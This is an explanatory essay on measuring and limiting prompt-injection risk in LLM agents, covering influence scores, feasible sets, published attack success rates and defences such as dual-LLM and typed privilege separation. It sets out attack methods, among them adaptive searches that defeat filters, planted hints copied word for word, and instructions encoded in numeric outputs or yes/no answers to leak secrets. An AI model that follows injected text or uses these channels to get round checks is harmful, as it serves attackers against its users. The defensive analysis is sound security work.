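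Confident decisions are common. Xu and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B gives its top token more than 99% of the probability in one out of five outputs. An agent's confident outputs are likely to include short answers such as "yes", the name of an obvious tool or the digits of an account number copied from an invoice. Attackers also want instructions that a model follows reliably, and the model will often be confident in the outputs those instructions produce. Some of the most effective injections could therefore have very low scores.

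To see how much this matters in practice, Xu and colleagues measured how well each method separated inputs that affected an output from inputs that did not, using the programs on which they had tested Sightline. On the most confident fifth of outputs, the original GIF had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.65, depending on the model, so for one model it did no better than guessing. The researchers tried to help GIF by adding up the influence on the first 32 output tokens, which raised the range to 0.63–0.75. Sightline reached 0.91–0.96. Xu and colleagues were testing their own tool and wrote the competing implementations themselves, but GIF's poor results are what the mathematics predicts.

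Low scores on confident outputs also make GIF less useful on other outputs. In a test with Qwen3-8B, Xu and colleagues set GIF's threshold so that it missed 5% of the real flows. All the misses were in the most confident fifth of outputs, where GIF missed 27.4% of the real flows. That threshold was so low that GIF also kept 88.9% of the false flows. A team using GIF to clean up its taint labels would therefore have removed only about one unnecessary label in nine.

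### Why GIF can rank words but not risks

These results seem to conflict with GIF's good performance on AgentDojo, probably because the two groups used the scores differently. For any given output token, the model's confidence is the same whichever part of the input GIF is measuring, so high confidence lowers all the scores together and largely preserves their order. With only two possible tokens, the order does not change at all. If the injected instruction moves the model's token scores five times as strongly as the system prompt does, its influence is 25 times as high, whether the model is 60% or 99.99% certain.

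Štorek and colleagues relied on this order. They looked for the words that most influenced one action at a time, and avoided comparing raw scores between methods because the scales differ. Xu and colleagues applied one threshold to many different outputs, so differences in confidence affect the results.

Triage also requires comparing actions. In the office assistant example, suppose the email moves the model's scores equally for the reminder and the 10,000-euro payment, but the model is 60% certain about the reminder and 99.99% certain about the payment. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.24 for the reminder and about 0.0001 for the payment, so the reminder would get an influence score 2,400 times as high. GIF could correctly identify the sentence that led to each action and still wrongly rank the reminder above the payment.

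One way to remove this error is to correct for confidence by leaving out the factor p(1 − p) and measuring only how strongly the email moves the model's scores. But this still measures only the effect of a small change near the current email. It doesn't show whether another email could move the scores far enough to reverse the decision, or whether the decision involves a calendar entry or a bank transfer.

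Repetition can also hide influence. If two emails contain the same instruction, deleting either one may change nothing, because the model still follows the other. An attacker can easily send the same instruction twice. Xu and colleagues added two extra copies of a value to prompts and measured how well methods could distinguish the original from an unrelated piece of text. The AUROC of a method that removes one piece of text at a time fell from 0.93–0.97 to 0.54–0.69. GIF in its original form scored 0.42–0.57. Cai and colleagues' definition of implicit influence for NeuroTaint has the same gap, since it replaces one source and leaves everything else unchanged.

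Attention has the same problem in theory. Xu and colleagues also constructed a model in which an input receives almost no attention, although a different value in the same place would attract attention and reverse the output. They found nothing so extreme in their data, where all 11,746 real flows in Qwen3-8B received noticeable attention in at least 11 parts of the model. But Sightline, like GIF, is designed to explain an existing output, and neither tool estimates what other outputs the sender could have obtained.

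### Factual and potential influence

Statisticians call the missing measure potential influence. *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity* (Gao, Kannan and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes it from factual influence. Factual influence is the effect a cause has as it currently occurs, and potential influence is the effect it could have if it occurred differently. In the paper's example, an imaginary city has very few smokers, but smoking inevitably causes lung cancer. Smoking therefore has little factual influence on cancer there but very high potential influence.

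The difference can be large. Suppose one resident in 1,000 smokes, all smokers get lung cancer and nobody else does. The mutual information between smoking and cancer is only about 0.011 bits, because almost everyone is a healthy non-smoker and there is little uncertainty about who has cancer. If half the residents smoked, the mutual information would be 1 bit, even though smoking would be no more dangerous to each smoker.

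An inbox is similar. Perhaps one email in 100,000 contains an instruction that makes an agent pay a fraudulent invoice, so the senders' influence on payments is tiny when averaged over ordinary mail. But an attacker can choose to send the one email that works.

Gao and colleagues measure potential influence by Shannon capacity, the highest mutual information that any distribution of inputs can produce:

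capacity = maximum, over all distributions of X, of information(X; Y)

X is the cause and Y is the outcome. In the city, the maximum is 1 bit, reached when half the residents smoke.

*GIF* also calls its score a capacity, which can be confusing. The formula assumes one fixed distribution, a small random cloud around the current embeddings, and calculates the information for that distribution. It does not search for the most informative inputs, so the score measures a form of factual influence.

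In the two-token model, a sender who can choose between u = 1 and u = −1 determines the output almost perfectly, so the capacity is almost exactly 1 bit. But the GIF score at u = 1, with τ = 0.01, is only six billionths of a bit.

Potential influence is closely related to the feasible set. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves that the channel capacity of a deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same input, is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. Lacombe and Bardin divide this capacity by its largest possible value to get quantitative control.

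Two of the properties that Gao and colleagues require of a good measure also apply well to attackers. The first is that the score reaches its maximum only if each possible outcome has some input that produces it, which is the same condition as strong control. The second is that the score depends on the range of outcomes, not on how many inputs lead to each one. If an attacker can phrase a payment instruction in a thousand ways that all have the same effect, they give no more control than one. A simpler measure that treats every possible input as equally likely lacks the second property. It would also work badly for emails, because almost every possible email is harmless and the few dangerous ones would hardly affect the average.

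Language model output is often partly random, which lowers the capacity. Suppose an agent never makes a certain payment on its own, but makes it 30% of the time when an attacker sends the right email. The capacity is only about 0.18 bits, even though a 30% chance of losing 10,000 euros is serious and the attacker can try again. Capacity also treats all outcomes as equally important, the same weakness that Lacombe and Bardin found when they counted feasible values. Potential influence shows what an attacker can determine, but a team would still have to judge how likely and how harmful each outcome is.

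The hiring agent illustrates why a team cannot simply use factual influence instead. The 82 bits measure the effect of one CV. A team cannot tell from them whether the same applicant could have obtained a salary of $500,000, or made the agent reject every other candidate or send their CVs to an outside address. If the applicant had submitted an honest CV, GIF would have had no injected instruction to find, but the agent would have been just as vulnerable to the next applicant. Teams usually want to rank such weaknesses before anyone exploits them, when their logs contain only ordinary documents.

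Replacing an input gets closer to its potential influence than measuring the effect of a small change, but a single replacement can easily mislead. Xu and colleagues replaced inputs behind Qwen3-8B's most confident outputs and generated the outputs again. They tried a new value written by a language model, three values taken from other prompts, and no value at all. In 84 cases, the value written by the language model left the output unchanged but another value changed it, so testing only the first would have wrongly suggested that the input did not matter. None of the replacements were attacks, and someone searching for text that changes the output could presumably find more such cases.

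## Which values can an attacker reach through a language model?

In an ordinary program, an input either produces a value or it doesn't, and the feasible set contains every value that some input produces. Most agent applications pick each token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns, so the same email may lead to a payment in one run and not in another. To use the feasible set for agents, an analyst first has to decide how likely an outcome must be to include it.

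### Adding a probability to the feasible set

Write P(v = e | a) for the probability that a tool argument v takes the value e when the attacker supplies the input a, for instance a particular email. For a threshold p, the feasible set becomes:

F_p(v) = { e in D(v) : some attacker input a gives P(v = e | a) ≥ p }

In a program without randomness, every probability is 0 or 1, so this is the same set as before for any p above 0.

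The threshold must be above 0. A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so any string could appear by chance unless the application discards unlikely tokens. An agent that guessed a 20-digit account number at random would match a particular account about once in 10²⁰ tries. An email that contains the number and tells the agent to copy it might succeed one time in three. A threshold of 1% excludes the random guess but keeps the email attack.

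Some outcomes pass the threshold without an attacker. For example, an assistant that pays most genuine invoices will often pay after an honest email. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) accounts for this by running each test with hostile text and again with harmless text in the same place, then subtracting the outcome's rate with harmless text from its rate with hostile text. If an agent pays a disputed invoice in 32% of runs with the attacker's email and in 2% with a harmless one, the attacker's advantage is 30 percentage points.

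### What repetition does to a small chance

How low the threshold should be depends on how often the attacker can try. If each email independently has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n emails succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An outcome with a 1% chance per email has a 9.6% chance of happening at least once in 10 emails, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. Sending 100 emails costs almost nothing, so a security team shouldn't dismiss an outcome because it happens only once in 100 attempts. To include every outcome that an attacker has at least an even chance of achieving with 1,000 emails, the team needs a threshold of about 0.07% per email.

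An attacker's chance of success over many emails depends heavily on whether the attempts succeed independently. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every email has an independent 1% chance against every agent, or that every email works against one agent in 100 and none works against the other 99. Over 100 emails, the attacker's chance against a randomly chosen agent is 63% in the first case and still 1% in the second.

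Real tests show a mixture of the two. VentureBeat describes results from the system card (the developer's report on how it tested a model) for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 78% after eight attempts and come extremely close to 100% well before 200. Some scenarios must therefore have been much harder to attack than others.

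The formula can also underestimate the attacker's chance of success. An attacker who sees how an agent responds can improve the next email, so the hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first.

### Why a solver cannot compute the set

Lacombe and Bardin compute feasible sets from the conditions that a program's branches place on its input, but a language model has hardly any such branches. For a prompt of a given length, it performs almost the same sequence of multiplications and additions whatever the words are. Recording these operations therefore yields no useful conditions for ruling out values. An analyst could in principle write the calculation as a formula, but it would involve billions of weights and many nonlinear steps. Searching it for an email that leads to a particular account number is far beyond what SMT solvers can do.

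*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) proves an upper bound on the outputs that an attacker can reach through a single attention head when they control only part of its input. The bound does not cover a whole model, and even a fairly small one has more than a thousand attention heads with other calculations between them.

The remaining option is testing, which means trying inputs and recording the outputs. Blackwell and colleagues point out that an exact measurement of a large ordinary program would require running it on every possible input, and the same is true of a language model.

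### Attack searches give a lower bound

If a search finds an email that makes an agent send a contract to a competitor, the competitor is in the feasible set. The analyst can send the same email repeatedly to estimate its probability of success. If the search finds nothing, such an email may not exist, or the search may have been too weak to find it. The results are therefore a lower bound on the feasible set.

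Bhargava and colleagues carried out an early search of this kind. They borrowed the term "reachable set" from control theory, which studies how to steer a system towards a desired state. They took passages from Wikipedia, chose a token for the model to produce next, and used a computer to search for a short prompt that, placed before the passage, would make the model produce that token. They tested Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b.

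In at least 97% of cases, the search found a prompt of at most 10 tokens that made the model produce the token that actually came next in the Wikipedia text. For the 75 tokens that were originally most likely, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with a prompt of four tokens or fewer, so a low initial probability does not show that an output is out of reach.

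These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models had little or no training to resist injections, the target was a single token, and the search could use any string, including nonsense. Getting a complete tool call from a current agent is harder. But the percentages were lower bounds even for those models, because a better search could have raised them.

Searches against defended models show how far a weak search can fall short. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, conducted the study of twelve defences that Narisetty and colleagues recount. Some of the defences protect against malicious users rather than injected text, but the results for injection are clear enough:

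| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which clarify the user's task in the prompt | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injections | 2% | 96% |

Both columns for these defences come from AgentDojo, so the difference between them is mostly due to how hard the attacker tried. The researchers also tested four filters that try to recognise injections. Three let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the best, PIGuard, let through 71%. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time against MELON, which compares two runs of the agent, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how the defence worked.

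Even the adaptive computer search missed attacks that people found. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and compared their results with the automated search on a subset of the scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while the participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. A team relying on the automated search alone would have wrongly concluded that nearly a third of the scenarios were secure. Developers have since begun using public competitions to test agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a large one on indirect injection. Its organisers came from the security company Gray Swan AI, and the paper's co-authors include staff of Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and two government institutes.

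Many successful attacks do not necessarily mean a large feasible set. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that when a red team (a group that attacks a system to test it) finds more successful attacks, they may be the same attack repeated. To estimate a feasible set, a team should therefore count different outcomes, such as how many different contacts received the contract, rather than successful emails.

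### What 300 failed attempts prove

Unlike an attack search, random testing can put a statistical upper limit on how often an outcome occurs. If an outcome has a 1% chance of occurring in each trial, the chance of never seeing it in 300 independent trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 300 such trials without seeing the outcome, a team can therefore be 95% confident that its rate is below about 1%.

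Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, extend this reasoning to many outcomes at once. With N possible outcomes and an accepted error probability δ, the number of trials m must satisfy:

m ≥ max( N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) )

With that many trials, the chance of seeing every outcome whose probability is at least p is at least 1 − δ. For p = 1% and δ = 5%, the formula gives 299 trials for one outcome and 688 for the 50 contacts who might receive the contract.

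The guarantee is rigorous, but p has a different meaning here. Cheng and colleagues draw inputs at random from a distribution the tester chooses, so p is the probability of an outcome averaged over those inputs. An outcome belongs in the feasible set if even one input produces it with at least the threshold probability. If one email in a million causes a fraudulent payment every time, the payment belongs in the set even at a threshold of 99%, but a test of 300 random emails will almost certainly miss it. Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees do not transfer to a different input distribution, and an attacker's emails come from a different one.

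Random testing can underestimate the size of the set just as badly. Under any fixed distribution of inputs, at most 100 outcomes can each have a probability of 1%, because the probabilities add up to 1. F_p has no such limit. If an agent reliably copies account numbers from invoices, then for every possible account number there is an email that produces it, so all of them are in the set.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an Auto Mode in which an automatic safety check replaces requests for the user's approval. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes how Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test this mode against prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried his own attack, which succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small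 sample.

If all 720 runs were independent, zero successes would put the success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. If the ten repetitions of each scenario always had the same result, there were effectively only 72 trials, and the limit would be about 4%. Both limits are far below 60%. The firm's result may have been accurate for its own scenarios, which did not include anything like Rehberger's attack.

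### Injection rates in 2026 system cards

Developers now publish injection rates for new models, and some of the tests use adaptive attacks. The table shows some 2026 figures. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) took the results for Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 from Anthropic's June 2026 system card. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the figures OpenAI published in October.

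| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no extra safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
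| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct injection | – | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | – | 2.87% |

The same model can be very secure in one setting and easy to attack in another. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test but failed in most of the graphical scenarios. The graphical test may have been small, since its rates of 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 successes out of 14. GPT-6 Sol resists attacks typed directly into the conversation much better than attacks that arrive in outside content, the kind that matters for an agent reading email. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern for an earlier OpenAI model.

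A low percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. If Fable 5's 0.41% is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, and attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 tries would succeed at least once 56% of the time against Fable 5 and over 98% of the time against Opus 4.8. If the percentages are instead shares of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, both models are far more secure.

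Models seem to be getting better at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, and that Sonnet 5 is more robust than Sonnet 4.6. Newer models have since been released, including Fable 5.2 in November. But no leading developer has made its models fully resistant. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

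All these figures combine different outcomes, which is their main limitation for determining a feasible set. A success rate of 2.87% does not show whether attackers could make the agent do one thing or a thousand. A team would need to measure a separate rate for each outcome it cares about, in its own application.

### If the attacker can make the model write anything

Measuring the feasible set may be pointless. If an attacker can steer a model into writing any string, the attacker has strong control over every free-text argument. A team could then infer everything the measurement would show from the taint label and the fact that the argument is free text.

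An attacker who controls text that a model reads can quite plausibly make it output any value. The searches by Bhargava and colleagues suggest this, but a simpler argument is that a useful assistant must be able to copy names, addresses and account numbers unchanged from an email into a tool call. The attacker can write any account number in the email, so an agent that copies reliably can produce any account number. Training a model never to copy account numbers from emails would also prevent it from paying genuine invoices.

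One reply is that models are harder to steer than the objection assumes, and that some are measurably harder to steer than others. The system cards and experiments by Cheng and colleagues support this. Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models to write stories at a given level of formality between 0 and 1, and another model scored the results. They counted a level as reachable only if the model could reach it from most starting conversations, a sensible requirement for an attacker who can't see the rest of the agent's context.

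Without examples in the prompt, none of the three models covered the full range within five rounds of feedback. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Larger Qwen models covered more of the range than smaller ones. Even the largest, with 14 billion parameters, missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for choosing levels at random.

However, Cheng and colleagues also checked that some input could produce the requested levels, so the gaps show that ordinary requests often fail, not that the outputs are impossible. Similarly, the system cards can show that attacks on Fable 5 succeed less often than attacks on Opus 4.8 for a given amount of effort, but not that attacks would still fail with more effort. Spotlighting also looked secure, with a 1% attack success rate, before someone tried harder to break it.

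Differences between models are useful for choosing a model and estimating how often attacks will succeed, but much less useful for ranking findings within one organisation, where many agents may run on the same model. The office assistant uses one model for the reminder, the contract, the summary and the payment, so that model's general injection rate gives no basis for ranking them.

### Limits outside the model

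The other reply is that even if an attacker can make the model write anything, the application may limit what that text can do. Suppose the payment tool accepts only the number of an invoice already on file and takes the amount and the account from the company's records. The application would then ignore any account number the model wrote. For a given invoice, the agent could only pay it or leave it unpaid.

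Program code sets this limit, so the methods for ordinary software work again. An analyst can assume the model could output any string, then work out which values the code after it allows. The result is an upper bound on the feasible set, however good the attacker is. Zhou and colleagues made a similar worst-case assumption when they replaced an agent's task with the attacker's text. An attack search gives the lower bound. If the code allows 50 recipients for the contract and a search has reached 3 of them, the feasible set has between 3 and 50 members.

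A rule in the prompt does not set such a limit. Alpay and Alpay distinguish between annotating a boundary, for example by telling the model not to follow instructions in emails, and enforcing it. They express the difference in a bound on the probability that the agent carries out a forbidden action:

risk ≤ r × ( q × p_open + (1 − q) × δ )

Here, q is the probability that the hostile instruction remains visible to the model, and p_open is the probability that the model proposes the forbidden action if it does. If a defence has removed the instruction, the model may still propose the action by chance, with probability at most δ. The highest probability that a later check misses a forbidden proposal is r.

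A warning in the prompt leaves the instruction visible, so q is 1. If the model follows the instruction 20% of the time and there is no later check, r is also 1 and the risk is 20%. A check that misses 1% of forbidden proposals reduces the risk to 0.2%. If the application also removes the instruction in 90% of cases, and the model never proposes the action without the instruction, the risk falls to 0.02%.

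Multiplying by r can understate the risk when an attacker can choose between proposals. A check written in code usually treats the same proposal the same way every time. If it misses 1% of a test set, an attacker can look for proposals like those and use only them, which makes r effectively 1. A team is therefore better off asking which values the check accepts than how often it catches a bad one.

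Limits in code answer the objection well where they exist. They also distinguish the two labelled payments described earlier, because a team can check in the code, without measuring the model, whether an email can supply the account number and the amount.

Where the code accepts free text, the objection is largely right. The summary on the user's screen and the body of an outgoing message can each contain practically any text that fits into 200 tokens. For such arguments, a team should assume that the attacker can reach every value the code allows. A search can still show how reliably particular attacks work, but the team should not remove a value from the set because a search failed to reach it.

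## Can an agent's design limit those values instead of measuring them?

A developer can keep the feasible set small by building limits into the agent's code. One way is to have one model read the untrusted text and another take the actions, and to restrict what passes between them.

### A quarantined model and a privileged one

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, paired a quarantined model, like the one FIDES later used, with a privileged model that can call tools but never receives untrusted text. An ordinary program called the controller sits between them. It runs the tools, stores each result under a name, and passes only the names to the privileged model.

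Willison allowed one exception to this separation. The privileged model may read the quarantined model's answer if the controller has checked that it is one of a fixed set of categories. Later designs build on this exception.

Like CaMeL's fixed plan, the basic pattern does not protect the values that pass through it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the quarantined model finds an email address in an untrusted text and the privileged model passes it by name to the email tool. Whoever wrote the text can choose any address as the recipient.

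The pattern also fails at tasks where the next step depends on what the text contains. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, tested strict separation on 232 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in public code. The acting model could not read the bug reports and fixed none of the bugs. An undefended agent fixed 61.2% of them but also carried out the attacker's instruction in 97% of the attacked tasks.

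*ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the security of groups of agents, includes a "dual-LLM" defence that loosens the separation by letting the privileged model read the quarantined model's summary of each tool result. The quarantined model's prompt forbids long quotations, untrusted URLs and anything that looks like a directive. But the prompt can't enforce these rules, and the summary is free text, so this version sets no useful upper bound.

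Willison called his own solution "pretty bad", partly because the protection fails if a single mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of information flow in agents, likewise warns of errors at the boundary between the part of a system that tracks data and everything around it.

### Letting only numbers and fixed choices through

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) extends Willison's exception into a general method. The quarantined model may send the privileged model integers, decimal numbers, booleans and enums, which are choices from a list of strings that the developer wrote in advance. Free text can still be passed in a variable that the privileged model cannot read. The application enforces the types with structured output, a feature of most commercial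 models that forces a response into a given format.

An attacker can write "create a file called backdoor.py" in a bug report, but cannot express it as a score from 0 to 10. Jacob and colleagues built three agents on this principle, all for tasks that strict separation cannot handle:

- A shopping agent needs to know what customers think of a product. For each review, the quarantined model returns two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged model sees the median of each score and the number of reviews.
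- A scheduling agent negotiates a meeting by email. The quarantined model converts the other person's messages into a list of preset one-hour slots.
- A bug-fixing agent receives a category from a list of 52, an estimate of the difficulty, and a list of suspicious code regions. Each region consists of a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as "region suspected to contain the bug".

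| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, with types | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, with types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling, GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping and scheduling agents lost no successes, presumably because a few scores or time slots contain most of what they need. The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes. Bug reports explain the problem in words, and a file number and a category are a poor substitute. The agent still did far better than one that could not read the reports at all.

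The zeros in the last column are weak evidence on their own, because each agent faced only one fixed injection text. The design provides a stronger argument, because an instruction to create a file cannot reach the privileged model as text, whatever the report contains. But designing the format takes work. Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing on a separate set of tasks before they settled on one for the bug-fixing agent.

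The scheduling agent has a weakness that this test would probably have missed. The quarantined model writes a free-text description of the meeting, which goes into the user's calendar through a variable that the privileged model cannot read. The privileged model can read the calendar, though, so it could see the attacker's text during the next scheduling task unless the application hides such descriptions. The test used one email thread for each pair of people, so it didn't include a later task in which this could happen.

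### Types as part of the label in FIDES

Costa and colleagues take a similar idea and attach it to the taint label. In FIDES, a label can have two parts, the usual security label and a type. The types form an order by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

A policy can then accept an untrusted boolean where it would reject an untrusted string. The label still marks the data as untrusted, and it now also limits the feasible set.

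This makes it possible to handle the request to look for a meeting invitation in the inbox and add it to the calendar, which the strict policy blocked:

```
read_emails(number=3)                             # #emails, untrusted
query_llm("Meeting request?", #emails, bool)      # #answer, untrusted boolean
inspect(#answer)                                  # planner reads yes or no
query_llm("Extract the details", #emails, event)  # #event, untrusted
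set_event(#event)
```

After the third line, the planner's context contains untrusted data, so the strict policy would refuse the last call. A looser policy can allow that call because the untrusted data in the context is a single yes or no. Costa and colleagues think a boolean on its own is unlikely to carry an injection, which seems right.

But the one-bit limit applies only to what the planner has read. The variable `#event` goes straight to the calendar, and the sender of the email chooses the date, time and participants. One bit is the correct bound on the sender's control over whether an entry appears, but it greatly understates their control over what the entry contains.

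Nobody seems to have measured how well typed answers work in FIDES. Costa and colleagues left them out of their AgentDojo experiments because most of the tasks did not need them, so the system's record of no successful injections was achieved without this feature. Typed answers would help with tasks where the next step depends on the data. These make up about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, but at most 10% of the office and travel tasks. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in the company's toolkit for building agents, but Microsoft's *Information-flow control* still lists constrained answers as future work.

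### Upper bounds for the email agent

If the code allows N outcomes, an email can determine at most log₂ N bits of the result. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, derives the same kind of bound from the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Under this inequality, processing a message cannot increase the information it carries about its source, so the bound holds for any model, including one that follows every instruction it reads.

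Suppose the office assistant's code enforces the outcomes listed for its four flows, and the model that writes the summary has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens:

| Flow | Outcomes the code allows | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| A: reminder | 2 | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| B: recipient of the contract | 50 | log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits |
| C: summary of 200 tokens | 100,000²⁰⁰ | 200 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 3,320 bits |
| D: payment | 2 | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |

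Metere's version counts a refused call as one more outcome. If the email could also stop the assistant from sending the contract, flow B would have 51 outcomes and a bound of 5.7 bits.

When several flows are combined, their numbers of outcomes multiply and their bits add. The reminder, the recipient and the payment have 2 × 50 × 2 = 200 combinations, or 7.6 bits. A security team could read all 200. The summary has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so the team would have to reason about it in general terms.

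Like the earlier counts of feasible values, the table does not rank the risks, because the bits do not measure how much harm each value does.

A type alone does not guarantee a small bound either. An integer with up to 1,000 digits has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values, the same number as the summary. The shopping agent's scores stop at 10, but the general method of Jacob and colleagues permits any integer. To set a bound, a developer has to specify a range as well as a type, and the code has to reject anything outside that range.

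### How small answers add up

An agent rarely asks only one question. If the quarantined model gives K answers and each has N options, there are Nᴷ possible sequences:

upper bound = K × log₂ N bits

Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 cases. Five are enough to pick one of 32 characters, which covers the alphabet and a little punctuation, so 500 answers can spell out a 100-character instruction. A list of 100 small integers could spell out the same instruction in a single response, with each integer standing for a character.

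Jacob and colleagues say they limit list length to prevent such decoding attacks. But in their bug-fixing agent, the quarantined model chooses how many code regions to list. In a repository with 2,048 files of at most 1,024 lines, one region can carry 34 bits: 11 for the file, 10 for each of its two line numbers and 3 for the role. Twenty regions can carry 680 bits, enough for slightly more than 100 characters of ordinary keyboard text.

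A working attack would require more than capacity. The privileged model would also have to treat line numbers as letters, decode them and follow the decoded instructions, and nothing obvious would cause it to do so. Jacob and colleagues report no such attack, but they did not search for one.

The typed labels in FIDES do not count repeated answers. When the planner combines two pieces of data, it joins their types, and the join of two booleans is a boolean. The context would therefore have the same label after ten yes-or-no answers as after one, so a policy that allows that label because one bit is harmless would allow up to ten bits. To enforce a limit on the total, the application has to keep a separate count, add log₂ N bits for each answer the planner reads, where N is the number of possible answers, and stop when the count reaches the limit.

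Combining answers in code often gives a tighter limit than adding up the bits in each answer. In the shopping agent, the two scores for one review have 11 × 11 = 121 combinations, or 6.9 bits, so 100 reviews could carry almost 700 bits. The privileged model receives only the two medians. Each median can take 21 values, from 0 to 10 in steps of a half, so together they carry at most 8.8 bits however many people write reviews. The number of reviews adds a little more.

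Hu and colleagues limited the length of messages instead of their type. In Twin Agent, one model reads the untrusted text and everything the acting model has done so far, then sends the acting model a short hint about the next step. For the bug-fixing tasks, a hint could have at most 100 characters. Another language model checked each hint for injections. The agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs, about as many as the undefended agent, and no standard attack succeeded.

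An adaptive attack was more successful. Hu and colleagues used an automated search to write persuasive hints of the permitted length, then planted an instruction in the bug report to copy one word for word. In a separate test of this step, the model that read the reports copied the hint every time. In the full test, the acting model carried out the harmful action in 11 of 232 tasks, or 4.7%. These attacks succeeded partly by chance, since none of the 11 worked again when the researchers repeated each one five times.

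A hint of 100 keyboard characters is long enough to contain a command to delete a file. It can carry about 657 bits, and the acting model may receive a new hint at every step. Hu and colleagues rely on the observation that current models are hard to hijack with short texts, and acknowledge that this gives no formal guarantee. Typed values preserved less of the useful work in the experiment by Jacob and colleagues, but their protection does not depend on how well the acting model resists injected instructions.

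### A wrong value of the right type

Types prevent a text from acting as an instruction, but an attacker can still make the quarantined model return any value the type allows. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent this kind of deception, which they treat as a separate problem from prompt injection.

The distinction matters little for triage. If the office assistant asks a quarantined model whether an invoice is genuine, "yes" is a valid boolean, and that one bit is enough for the attacker to obtain 10,000 euros.

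The effect of a wrong value depends on what the code does with it. Suppose the code takes the median of the support scores from a product's reviews, and four reviews have scores of 8, 8, 9 and 9. A malicious fifth review can only make the median 8 or 9. If the malicious review is the only one, it determines the score. In the bug-fixing agent, a false report can direct the privileged model to the wrong file, where it will probably do useless work but might also damage working code.

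Some wrong values give the attacker nothing new. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that searches a user's files for invoices and emails them to the accounts department. An isolated model reads each file and answers only whether it contains an invoice. A malicious file can cause a false "yes", but the attacker could have gotten the same answer by supplying a real invoice.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) turns this kind of comparison into a formal test for leaks of private data. The test compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same checks, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an injection reveals only what an attacker could also have learned from the reference agent. Dongol used Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, to prove or refute this property for 25 small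 example agents.

One of the examples shows another implicit flow, in which a single yes-or-no answer can leak a secret. The agent gives a quarantined model the user's private notes together with the attacker's email, then sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the model's answer. Both numbers are constants from the plan and count as public, so checking the outgoing message's label doesn't reveal the leak. But an injected instruction can make the answer "yes" exactly when the notes have a certain value, and the attacker learns this from the reply.

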